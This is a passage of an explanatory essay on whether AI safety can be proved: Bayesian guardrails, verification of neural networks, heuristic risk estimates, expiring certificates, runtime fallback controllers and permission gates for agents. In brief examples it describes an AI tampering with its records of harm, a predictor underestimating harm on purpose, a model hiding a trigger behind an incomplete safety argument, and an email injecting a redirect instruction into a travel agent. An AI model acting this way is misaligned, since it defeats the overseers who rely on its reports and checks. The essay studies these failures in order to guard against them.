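| A | 70% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 26% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 30% |

The average chance of fire is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 2% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 2.1%. A guardrail that uses this average and allows up to 5% would approve the action. If C is true, the average underestimates the danger about fourteenfold. A guardrail that uses the highest plausible estimate would also approve the action at α = 10%, because only A and B are plausible and B predicts 2%. At α = 1%, C is plausible too, so the estimate rises to 30% and the guardrail blocks the action.

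Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the plausible set at every step. When it does, the highest risk predicted by any plausible theory is never lower than the true risk. If the three theories were equally probable at the start, α = 10% gives about 70% confidence and α = 1% gives about 97%. The set of theories resembles the sets used in imprecise probability, except that the agent can narrow it by learning.

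The proof again relies on the true theory's probability being unlikely to fall far, and it holds even if circumstances change over time. If all the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler rule eventually works: using the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, which here is C. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten possible actions and up to 25 rounds, in which too high a reward causes an explosion. With small values of α, the guardrail prevented most explosions by blocking almost every action, so the agent earned little. With large values, it allowed too many dangerous actions. With intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. Even a perfect guardrail approves each action separately, so the small risks it allows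 still add up over the rounds.

The agent could also tamper with the records of harm. The theories "this causes harm" and "this causes a record of harm" make the same predictions until the recording first fails. If α is small enough, both probably stay plausible until then, so the guardrail can block the first act of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

### A predictor with nothing to gain

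Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Its main project is "Scientist AI", a system with no goals of its own that predicts what will happen, including what harm an action might do. LawZero wants to use it as a guardrail for other AI systems.

In practice such a predictor would be a trained neural network, which might underestimate harm on purpose. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that this is very unlikely if the network is trained in the right way. The training data distinguish "somebody claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor learns to explain what people say without adopting their aims. The training also never rewards the predictor for the real-world effects of its answers.

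The theorem groups predictors by loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the ideal Bayesian ones. Let *R* be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. For example, if *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

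The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, so the safety case depends mainly on the reasons for thinking that *R* and *C* are small. *R* is thought to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which random predictors almost never make, and *C* because training gives no signal pointing towards those errors. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody can compute *R* or *C* in practice. Researchers could disprove a proposed value of *R* by finding many dangerous predictors with similar loss, but failing to find any would not confirm it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore calls the result a formal case based on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The result doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents built around the predictor.

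### If the mentor is wrong

Kosoy requires an advisor who never enters a trap, and Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem exempts the mentor's actions. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot as the mentor for flying and a surgeon for surgery, but a technology that nobody has used before may have no such expert.

Every decision by a fallible mentor also adds a little risk. The probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero, but it may fall too slowly to keep the total risk finite, as it would if it were 1/*t* at step *t*.

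These designs let the mentor act, rather than just approve the agent's plans, because people may fail to see the danger in a series of actions that would never have occurred to them. But acting takes time, and *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that robots which ask too often can overwhelm their human operators. It adds that a robot's uncertainty is unlikely to reveal every dangerous situation.

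The Bayesian guardrail does not need a mentor, but it may block nearly every action. Bengio and colleagues suggest bringing back a mentor to reduce the blocking.

### If the calculation is too hard

Cohen and Hutter can let their agent consider every computable world, but no computer could do the updating. Bengio and colleagues say that finding the plausible theories is much harder than just estimating the probabilities. They propose training neural networks to approximate the calculation, but then the bound no longer holds automatically, and the AI under supervision may learn to exploit the network's errors. LawZero's theorem addresses the possibility that the network itself is working towards harm, but the network can still make ordinary errors.

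The calculation is more manageable for some physical systems. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) studies machines that engineers can describe by how energy flows through them. The controller learns the energy function from data, and a barrier function like the one for the island grid has to work for every model in a plausible set. If that set has a 99% probability of containing the true model, the machine has at least a 99% probability of staying safe for unlimited time, given the data and the assumed form of the model.

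Guardrails for language-model agents are much less rigorous. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that use a model's predictions of an action's consequences. Relying more heavily on the predictions didn't consistently improve safety. Blocking actions based on them sometimes helped, but it could also stop agents from finishing their tasks, and it cost much more to run.

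### If the truth is not on the list

A smaller set of hypotheses makes the calculation easier but is more likely to leave out the truth, so learning still leaves the choice between a loose model and a tight one. All three Bayesian guarantees require the true world to have nonzero probability from the start.

Later work relaxes this premise only in part. Plaut and colleagues make their main assumption about the mentor's policy, which may be much simpler than the world. LawZero's theorem measures danger by the ideal Bayesian predictions rather than by what would actually happen, and it does not establish whether those predictions cover the relevant hazards. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is not among those considered and the data are independent, belief concentrates on the theories closest to it. But the theory that is closest overall can still be badly wrong about a rare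 disaster.

Suppose a new kind of payment empties the family's account once in 10,000 uses, but every theory the agent considers gives this a probability of zero. There is about a 90% chance that the first 1,000 payments are uneventful, in which case all the theories still fit the data. Even the most pessimistic theory puts the risk at zero, so the guardrail approves the next payment. When a payment finally empties the account, the agent has to divide by zero to update its beliefs with Bayes' theorem. Kosoy's algorithm can reach the same point, after which its behaviour can be arbitrary.

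## Can anything be proved about the trained network itself?

In practice, a trained neural network would have to approximate the calculations behind these guarantees, and the guarantees don't cover its mistakes. Another approach is to prove something about the network directly. A trained network suits proof well in some ways, because it is a fixed mathematical function, its developers know every number in it, and a proof about it stays valid as long as those numbers don't change.

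### Limits on each neuron

A network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries to prove that the network's output meets the condition for every input in the set, or to find an input for which it doesn't. The most common condition is local robustness, which means that no small change to a given input alters the network's answer. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a small change might raise or lower each colour value by at most one step on a scale of 255 steps. That allows more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ pictures, so nobody can test them all.

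Most verifiers use bound propagation instead, which calculates limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer. Suppose a car brakes whenever a network's output *y* is above 0. A sensor reads *x* = 5 but may be wrong by up to 1, so we want to prove that *y* > 0 for every *x* from 4 to 6. The network has two neurons, *a* and *b*. Each computes a simple sum and replaces a negative result with 0, an operation known as ReLU:

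*a* = ReLU(2*x* − 6)
*b* = ReLU(*x* − 5)
*y* = *a* − 3*b*

The simplest method passes a range of values through each step. As *x* goes from 4 to 6, *a* goes from 2 to 6 and *b* from 0 to 1, so *y* is at least 2 − 3 × 1 = −1. This lower limit is correct, but the proof needs one above 0. It is too low because the method combines the lowest *a*, at *x* = 4, with the highest *b*, at *x* = 6.

A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on *x*. In this range *a* is exactly 2*x* − 6, and *b* is never above the straight line (*x* − 4)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. Therefore

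*y* ≥ (2*x* − 6) − 3(*x* − 4)/2 = *x*/2,

which is at least 2, so the car always brakes. The line is a sound over-approximation, since it only ever makes *b* too large. Other verifiers keep track of such connections with zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as a centre point plus limited movement in several fixed directions.

If the limits are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases. When *x* is at most 5, *b* is 0 and *y* = 2*x* − 6, which is at least 2. When *x* is at least 5, *y* = 9 − *x*, which is at least 3. Each case is exact, but every neuron the verifier splits can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons could need about 10⁹⁰ cases.

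Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the exact problem is NP-hard, so every known method takes exponentially long on some networks. It is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "*A* or not *B* or *C*", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes them all true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(*B* − *A* − *C*) gives 1 when the example clause is false and 0 otherwise. A network can add up one such neuron per clause, plus a penalty for inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Its output reaches 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

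### What is within reach

Particular networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare thirteen tools on the same problems with the same time limits. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear limits like the one above with case splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proof or counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, settled 3,108.

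| Task | Parameters in the network | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a small drone stable | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Classifying images with VGG16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

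The collision problems used to take from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all of them in less than two minutes each. The difficulty of a problem depends only partly on the size of the network. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow changes to only a single pixel. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are hard to verify even when they are tiny, and the ones in the competition had only two or three layers. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the organisers penalised it for ten answers on other problems. The transformer problems were unlikely to expose a false proof, because their designers had removed most of the images with counterexamples.

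Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, as *Position* recommends, but it then makes more mistakes. One of the competition's image classifiers got 84% of its test images right, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it was both correct and robust on 66%. When the changes to the images were four times as large, those figures fell to 57% and 35%.

The competition problems most useful for an unlimited future involve safety certificates, which are neural networks that do the same job as the barrier function for the island grid. The verifier has to show, for every state in a bounded region, that a system that starts out safe stays safe. The winner settled all twelve of these problems, proving six certificates and refuting six. The systems had two to six state variables, and the proofs rely on models of how those systems move.

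Most of these results also require more trust than a proof in Lean does. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or unsupported. The competition doesn't yet require a proof that a separate program can check, though the organisers eventually want to. Until then, anyone relying on a result has to trust the whole verifier.

### Rounding errors

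Many verifiers use exact arithmetic in their proofs, but computers round numbers. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 equals 16,777,216. So a network that adds 16,777,216 to its input and then subtracts the same number should return 1 when given 1, but it returns 0.

In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that an attacker could exploit this. They took a trained image classifier and a verifier that was supposed to give exact answers, and searched for images that the verifier rated as only just robust. They then found small changes to those images that made the running network give a different answer, although the verifier had ruled this out. They also built networks whose weights led another verifier to certify false claims. As in the binary search failure, the proofs applied to mathematical numbers, but the computer used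 different ones.

The remedy is to include rounding in the limits. At least one of the competing tools, PyRAT, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can also affect their own check of counterexamples. They run every counterexample on one fixed version of the software, and a case close enough to the boundary might get a different result on another version.

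### Language models

Local robustness makes sense for a camera, whose readings are always slightly off, but it is much further from what people want of a language model. A guarantee that the model never helps anyone build a weapon would have to cover every possible request, not just small changes to one.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token messages. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try every message. It argues that practical verification needs sets of inputs with enough structure to handle many messages at once.

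The sentence problems in the table show one way to do this. Their designers took sentences in which people ask a chatbot whether it is human, or ask it for medical advice. They generated paraphrases of each, used a language model to turn these into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around each set of lists. The verifier had to prove or refute the claim that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. It refuted 662 of the 1,080 claims, though a point in a box may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs do not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

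Researchers have also proved properties of single layers inside language models. To interpret a layer, they often use a simpler stand-in network whose features people can label. In one example from *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), slightly rewording a sentence about culturing a pathogen changed its features to ones about workplace culture. Ladner and Althoff adapted network verifiers to prove how far a stand-in can differ from the real layer when words are replaced with synonyms. For one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, they could prove only that at least two or three of the 20 most active features survive such changes, though more may. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves limits for single attention layers of the same model. Nobody has yet extended these limits through a complete language model, because they become too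 loose or require too much computation over many layers.

### Proofs that use an explanation

An ordinary verifier works from a network's weights, without an explanation of how the network uses them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find that explanation, which might allow a much shorter proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on very small transformers trained to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 such models and devised 102 proof strategies. Each strategy uses a model's weights to calculate a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy over all inputs.

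The most obvious strategy is to run the model on all 17 million inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, which is 99.9% on average, and takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. If each input had 20 numbers instead of four, there would be about 10³⁶ inputs.

The models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy whichever gets the most attention. The researchers proved that because these models have only one layer, a model that gets certain simple sequences right, each with at most three different numbers, must get the more complicated ones right too. A proof that checks only the simple sequences takes about 34 million operations and guarantees 95% accuracy. Proofs that use the whole explanation of how the models work take about 2 million operations, but the best of them guarantees only 70%. Some of the other short proofs guarantee less than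 30%, and a few guarantee almost nothing.

The short proofs lose so much because the explanation accounts for only the main pattern in the weights and leaves small, irregular remainders. Suppose there are 10,000 remainders, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, their sum will typically be around 1 in size. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the signs are the same and the sum is 100 in size. Proving a tighter limit requires showing why the signs aren't all the same, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short reason. In their models, attention depends on a product of four matrices. When they simplified each matrix and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. The problem would recur in each of a large network's many layers.

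*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) mentions two further studies that use this method and describes it as a useful way to grade explanations, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee. There are still few such explanations. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, released a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. According to *AlgZoo*, the largest one that the center's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and they tried hard to understand one with 432 but failed.

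### The presumption of independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. The Center, which funded their project, has been developing this idea for several years. It calls such an estimate a heuristic argument. Like a proof, a heuristic argument follows the structure of a system, but it can change when someone raises a new consideration. The main principle is to treat two things as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) attempts to make this principle precise.

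Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about prime numbers. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The chance that a number near *n* is prime is about 1/ln *n*, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we presume that *n* and *n* + 2 are prime independently of each other, the chance that both are prime is about 1/(ln *n*)². Adding this up over all *n* below a million gives an estimate of about 6,250 twin prime pairs.

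The estimate changes when we notice that if *n* is odd, *n* + 2 is odd too. We had implicitly given the two numbers a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of both being odd, but the real chance is 1/2, so the estimate doubles to about 12,500. Division by 3 also requires a correction. If we assume independence, the chance that neither number is a multiple of 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The real chance is 1/3, so we multiply the estimate by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4 and get about 9,370. The same correction for 5 gives about 8,780. Corrections for all the larger primes bring the estimate to about 8,250, and the true number is 8,169.

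No step in this reasoning is a proof, but it gives a result within 1% of the truth without a search for twin primes. The same presumption, applied to the 10,000 remainders, gives a total of around 1 instead of 100. If someone later finds that many of the signs agree, the estimate goes up.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a general procedure, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns an estimate. Their main open problem is to find one that accepts good arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

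### Inputs that sampling never reaches

Heuristic arguments could be valuable for safety because they don't require finding a harmful input. Suppose a network does harm only when 40 internal conditions hold at once, and each holds for half of all inputs. If the conditions are independent, about one input in a trillion causes harm. Testers would probably never find such an input, but they could use a few thousand samples to estimate how often each condition holds, then multiply those frequencies.

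*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the more extreme example of a model that computes the scrambling function SHA-256. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the function as random makes it easy to estimate the chance of that output.

They hope to use such estimates on a model that behaves well in training and badly once in use. Testers would define a distribution that gives some probability to every input the model might receive, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output. This is attractive for an open-ended future because a distribution over all strings of tokens includes requests about technologies that don't exist yet. But each string then gets very little probability. If all 20-token messages are equally likely, one that triggers a catastrophe adds only about 10⁻⁹⁴ to the risk, and the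 estimate would have to be precise enough to detect that.

Wu and Hilton's experiments involved much larger probabilities. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, including Python code, Spanish words and strings of hexadecimal digits. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular token next. They first ran each model about 4 billion times on each kind of input to find the true frequencies, then selected tokens that came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion runs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

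Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that make the target token more likely, sample mostly from those, and then correct the estimate for this bias. One adjusts each position in the input separately, and the other changes one token at a time, taking the rest of the input into account. The other two extrapolate from ordinary samples. The more sophisticated of these splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It can then pair every first part with every second part, so 65,536 samples yield more than 4 billion combinations.

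Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The version that adjusts positions separately worked better on the smaller models, and the other version on the larger ones. The method based on independence came third, and a simple bell-curve extrapolation was barely better than guessing the same number every time. In this test, searching for bad inputs beat reasoning without them. Wu and Hilton remain interested in reasoning without them because a search can fail completely, as it would with SHA-256. They also point out that developers could train a model to lower its estimated risk. With importance sampling, this means training on the bad inputs somebody has found, which developers already do.

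*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no input that produces them and returns an estimate of zero. The independence method tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if *x* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it is uncorrelated with *x*², even though *x* determines *x*². The paper proposes estimating the probability in stages. If one input in ten reaches a first level of danger, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on, the probability of reaching the ninth level is one in a billion, and each stage is easy to measure.

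### Outperforming random sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output. The goal is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, for anything random sampling can estimate, some method that works from the network's structure should do at least as well. The conjecture is only that such methods can match sampling, so the rarest failures would require a stronger result.

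The Center reached this goal for one kind of network in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers untrained multilayer perceptrons, which are layered networks with random weights and without a transformer's attention mechanism. The usual way to estimate such a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. The new method calculates the distribution of values in each layer from the distribution in the layer before, without running the network. For example, if a neuron's sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the researchers also used it to estimate low probabilities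 and to train networks.

Later in 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reported methods that compete with sampling on several other random problems, including counting the solutions of random logic puzzles like the ones above.

These results advance the open problem of 2022, but they concern networks with random weights, which are close to the ideal case for presuming independence. Training adjusts all the weights together to produce particular behaviour, which creates the kind of hidden connections that the presumption leaves out. By 2025 the Center had made some progress on trained networks with two layers, but no general method exists for large models. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that handling trained networks is essential for any practical use, and suggests looking for a more structured distribution from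 which the trained weights could have been drawn at random. In 2025 David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Center, published a series of posts about obstacles to its plans, including one on the difficulty of finding explanations at all.

### Wrong without warning

A proof's conclusion holds whatever anyone discovers later, as long as its premises are true, but a later discovery can change a heuristic estimate even when every step was reasonable. In the twin-prime example, the first correction was sound, but it moved the estimate from 6,250 to 12,500, further from the truth. Nothing in the calculation showed that more corrections were needed. Mathematicians know when to stop correcting because they understand primes well and can count them to check the estimate. Researchers don't understand rare failures in a large network that well, and they can't count them to check.

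The estimate for the 40 conditions could be wrong in a more dangerous way. Suppose one input in a million contains a password that switches all of them on. The true risk is then at least one in a million, a million times the estimate. But the password would raise the frequency of each condition only from 50% to 50.00005%, which a few thousand samples could not detect. Somebody who knew about the password could correct the estimate, but could also hide the risk by not mentioning the password. An AI that wrote the argument for its own safety could therefore mislead people without making a false statement. Checking a proof doesn't require trusting its author in this way, because an incomplete proof fails the check.

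Estimates also need a precise definition of the harmful output. Wu and Hilton suggest that "writes buggy code" could be defined as writing code that a second language model classifies as buggy. The second model's classification errors would then affect the estimate.

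## Can the claim be cut down to something provable?

Nobody can yet prove that a large trained network will stay safe forever, and estimates that fall short of proof can be wrong without warning. Developers could instead try to prove a narrower claim. They could limit it to safety for a month, to safety in a single channel such as payments, or to the guarantee that a backup can always rescue the system. They could also limit it to the system's next version and leave later versions to whoever is in charge by then.

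### Certificates that expire

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a fixed period. If the verifier hasn't approved it again by the end, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode. The verifier has to consider only what can happen within the period, and the world model has to be accurate only for that long. People can also correct the world model before each renewal. If a payment company announces in March that it will charge fees from May, people can add the fees to the shopping agent's world model before its April renewal.

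A shorter period also gives the model less time to go wrong. Suppose the model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong each day. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a policy with a proof of safety is then at least 99.7% likely to be safe for a month, but the lower bound for a century is less than 3%.

A plan can be safe for the whole period being checked and still leave the system in a dangerous state. Suppose the island's generator is running at 60 MW, the battery holds 60 MWh, and the verifier has to check the AI's plan for the next hour. The AI plans to turn the generator down as fast as it can, reaching 40 MW at the end of the hour. Even if demand stays at its maximum of 100 MW, the battery has to supply only 50 MWh, so there will be no blackout within the hour and the plan passes. But if demand remains that high, the battery will be empty about ten minutes into the second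 hour, even if the generator's output rises as fast as possible. So a useful certificate also has to show that the system will be in a safe state when the period ends.

Switching the AI off isn't always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody should disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is on the road, so they ask for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. The problem is harder if a hospital or a food supply depends on the AI, because stopping it would do so much harm that reviewers would be under pressure to renew its permission to run.

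Even if every period ends safely, the risk of a mistake in the renewals adds up. Suppose the AI needs a new certificate every month, and each renewal has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error that nobody notices. A century has 1,200 renewals, so the chance of at least one such error is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

Weekly renewals would create more than four times as many opportunities for error, so shorter periods help only if each check becomes more reliable.

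But an error in a certificate need not lead to disaster. If the next review finds nine errors in ten before they do lasting harm, the chance of lasting harm over the century is about 11%. And if each renewal were 1% less likely to contain an error than the one before, the expected number of errors in all future renewals would be 0.1, so there would be at least a 90% chance that none of them ever contained an error. Time limits can therefore support a lasting claim, but only if people keep improving the checks.

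### A way back to safety

The one-hour plan failed because it left the island in a state from which nothing could prevent a blackout. Control engineers have a standard design for avoiding such states, called the simplex architecture. As *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains, an advanced controller normally runs the system, but nobody can verify that controller. A simpler baseline controller comes with a proof of safety. A verified decision module watches the system and switches to the baseline controller when necessary.

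The design distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety rule, from recoverable states, from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. A car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one. Because physical systems have inertia, the decision module must switch to the baseline controller while the state is still recoverable, and early enough that the system cannot leave the recoverable region before the next check.

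On the island, a state is admissible if the battery isn't overdrawn. If *s* is the worst shortfall that demand could cause, a state is recoverable when the battery holds at least the required reserve of *s*²/40 MWh. The baseline controller is the rule from the earlier proof, which raises the generator's output as fast as possible. Suppose the decision module checks once a minute. The required reserve can grow by at most 100 MWh per hour, and the battery can lose at most 100 MWh per hour, so the spare reserve shrinks by less than 3.4 MWh between checks. The AI can therefore take any action while the battery holds at least 3.4 MWh more than the required reserve.

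*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a real example, Auto GCAS, which stops fighter jets from flying into the ground. Its backup is a single fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. Engineers can study that manoeuvre far more thoroughly than everything a pilot or an AI might do before it starts.

For many systems, nobody knows how to build a baseline controller with a proof. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for one. Their backup can also be an unverified neural network, because a checker examines each of its plans before the system relies on it. In a self-driving car, the design would work like this:

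1. The AI proposes a command, such as accelerating.
2. The backup planner writes a sequence that starts with this command and ends in a state the car can stay in for ever. For example, the car might accelerate, brake, pull over and stop.
3. The checker uses its model to work out where the sequence could lead. If every possible result is safe, the car stores the sequence and carries out the first command.
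4. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the car carries out the next command in the sequence it stored earlier.

The safety proof is an induction like the one for the spending gate. The system starts with a stored sequence of commands that is safe forever. It can replace that sequence only with another that is safe forever, and after it carries out a command, the rest of the sequence is still safe forever. The proof holds whatever the AI and the backup planner propose.

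A checker that rejected every proposal would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, about usefulness. If the AI's commands always leave a way back to safety, and the planner and checker never miss it, the AI stays in control at every step. In one simulation, neural networks steered a group of F-16 fighter jets across a circle, and two jets collided. With the checker, 15 jets crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern like a roundabout.

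This design leaves much less to prove about the AI. Its next command has to leave a safe way out, but nobody has to predict what it will do over the next century. Only the final state has to be proved safe for ever. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could stop at the roadside, a drone could land at the nearest emergency site, and a group of aircraft could fly in separate circles until people intervene. Real aircraft would run out of fuel, so circling is safe for ever only in a model that leaves fuel out.

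For an AI that affects society, there may be no such final state. A parked car is fairly harmless, but an AI that stops working can't take back an email it has sent or a weapon design it has published. A state can also stop being recoverable without any change in the machinery. If the island's emergency plan is for engineers to run the generator by hand, the plan fails once the last of them retires, even though every meter reads the same as before.

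### Watching for a wrong model

The decision module needs an accurate world model to judge whether a state is recoverable. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring an AI in use for signs that the model is inaccurate, and switching to a backup if any appear. This can reduce the risk considerably, even if, as Hatfield-Dodds objects, a real guarantee would need no monitoring. If there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerously wrong, and the monitor would detect nine in ten such errors before they did damage, the remaining risk is 0.1%.

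How much monitoring helps depends on how the model fails. A monitor that compared the family's bank balance with the gate's recorded total would detect the first 40-euro fee, before the family lost any more. Monitoring would not help if the first visible sign of an error were a catastrophe.

The backup also has to work when the main model is wrong. If demand on the island reaches 110 MW, a monitor will detect it, but the proof about the baseline controller will no longer apply, because it assumed that demand never exceeds 100 MW. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a backup with fewer safety rules and its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions. The island's backup might disconnect homes to keep the hospital supplied. That is a weaker guarantee than preventing every blackout, but it could still hold at a demand of 150 MW.

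In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to agents built on language models. They argue that no single safeguard is enough, because the relevant facts become available at different times. One layer checks the agent's plan against the user's instructions and the rules. The next checks whether the current situation is within the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which engineers have certified the agent. The last controls the agent's movements as it acts.

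In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. A clinical procedure is under way in one of them, so the middle layer cancels that visit. The corridor to another is dim, so the robot has to move slowly. The middle layer also decides which tools the robot may use and how long it may work before the next checkpoint, so it can shorten that time when conditions are worse.

If each of three layers fails in at most 1% of tasks, then at most 3% of tasks involve any failure, whether or not the failures are related. But somebody has to estimate those percentages from past tasks, and Bensalem and colleagues say that keeping the guarantees valid when conditions change is an open problem.

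### Proofs about a single channel

Another way to reduce the claim is to limit what the AI can affect and prove something about that limit. The spending gate did this for a family's money, and the full scheme of Ciliberto and colleagues does it for several things at once. In their main example, a travel agency's AI agent must book a three-night trip for a family and obtain a visa within 30 days. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. If an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the gate blocks the attempt without having to recognise the email as an attack, because no valid proof can show that the address is approved.

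Ciliberto and colleagues first prove that the system's records comply with the contract at every moment, whatever the agent requests. To conclude that the family is safe, they need two more conditions:

- **Fidelity.** The records always describe the world correctly.
- **Adequacy.** If the records describe the world correctly and comply with the contract, the world is safe.

The 40-euro fee was a failure of fidelity, because the recorded total no longer limited how much money left the account. Fidelity also depends on what a record means. "The hotel confirmed the booking at 3 p.m." remains true if the hotel cancels at 5 p.m., but "the room is booked" doesn't. A family that wants to rely on the second statement needs a commitment from the hotel, and the proof can't make the hotel keep it.

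Adequacy can fail even when every record is accurate. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates and destinations match. The agent could comply with every clause and still book a trip that nobody can use. The rating rule has a similar weakness, because a hotel could write its description to impress the AI model that rates it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using AI assistants to search for outcomes that comply with a contract but defeat its purpose, and showing these outcomes to people before they sign. They have not tested how well this would work.

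The agent must also have no other way to act on the world. Ciliberto and colleagues would run it in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the family's credentials. Even then, if the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent sends to the model.

When these conditions hold, the proof covers any agent, including a malicious one or a successor that nobody has built yet. Narrow channels are therefore the most promising place to prove claims that have no end date. But a contract that protects the people who sign it may still harm others. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that binding commitments could support harmful coordination or make threats more credible.

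The scheme also covers only one agent under one contract. Ten thousand agents could each stay within a 2,000-euro limit and together spend 20 million euros on the same small island, leaving no rooms for anybody else. Proofs about payments and permissions also don't cover whether an AI is honest or whether it manipulates people.

### Responsibility for the next step

Developers could also limit how much of the future they take responsibility for. They would claim only that the next system is safe and leaves people, or better AI systems, able to judge the one after it.

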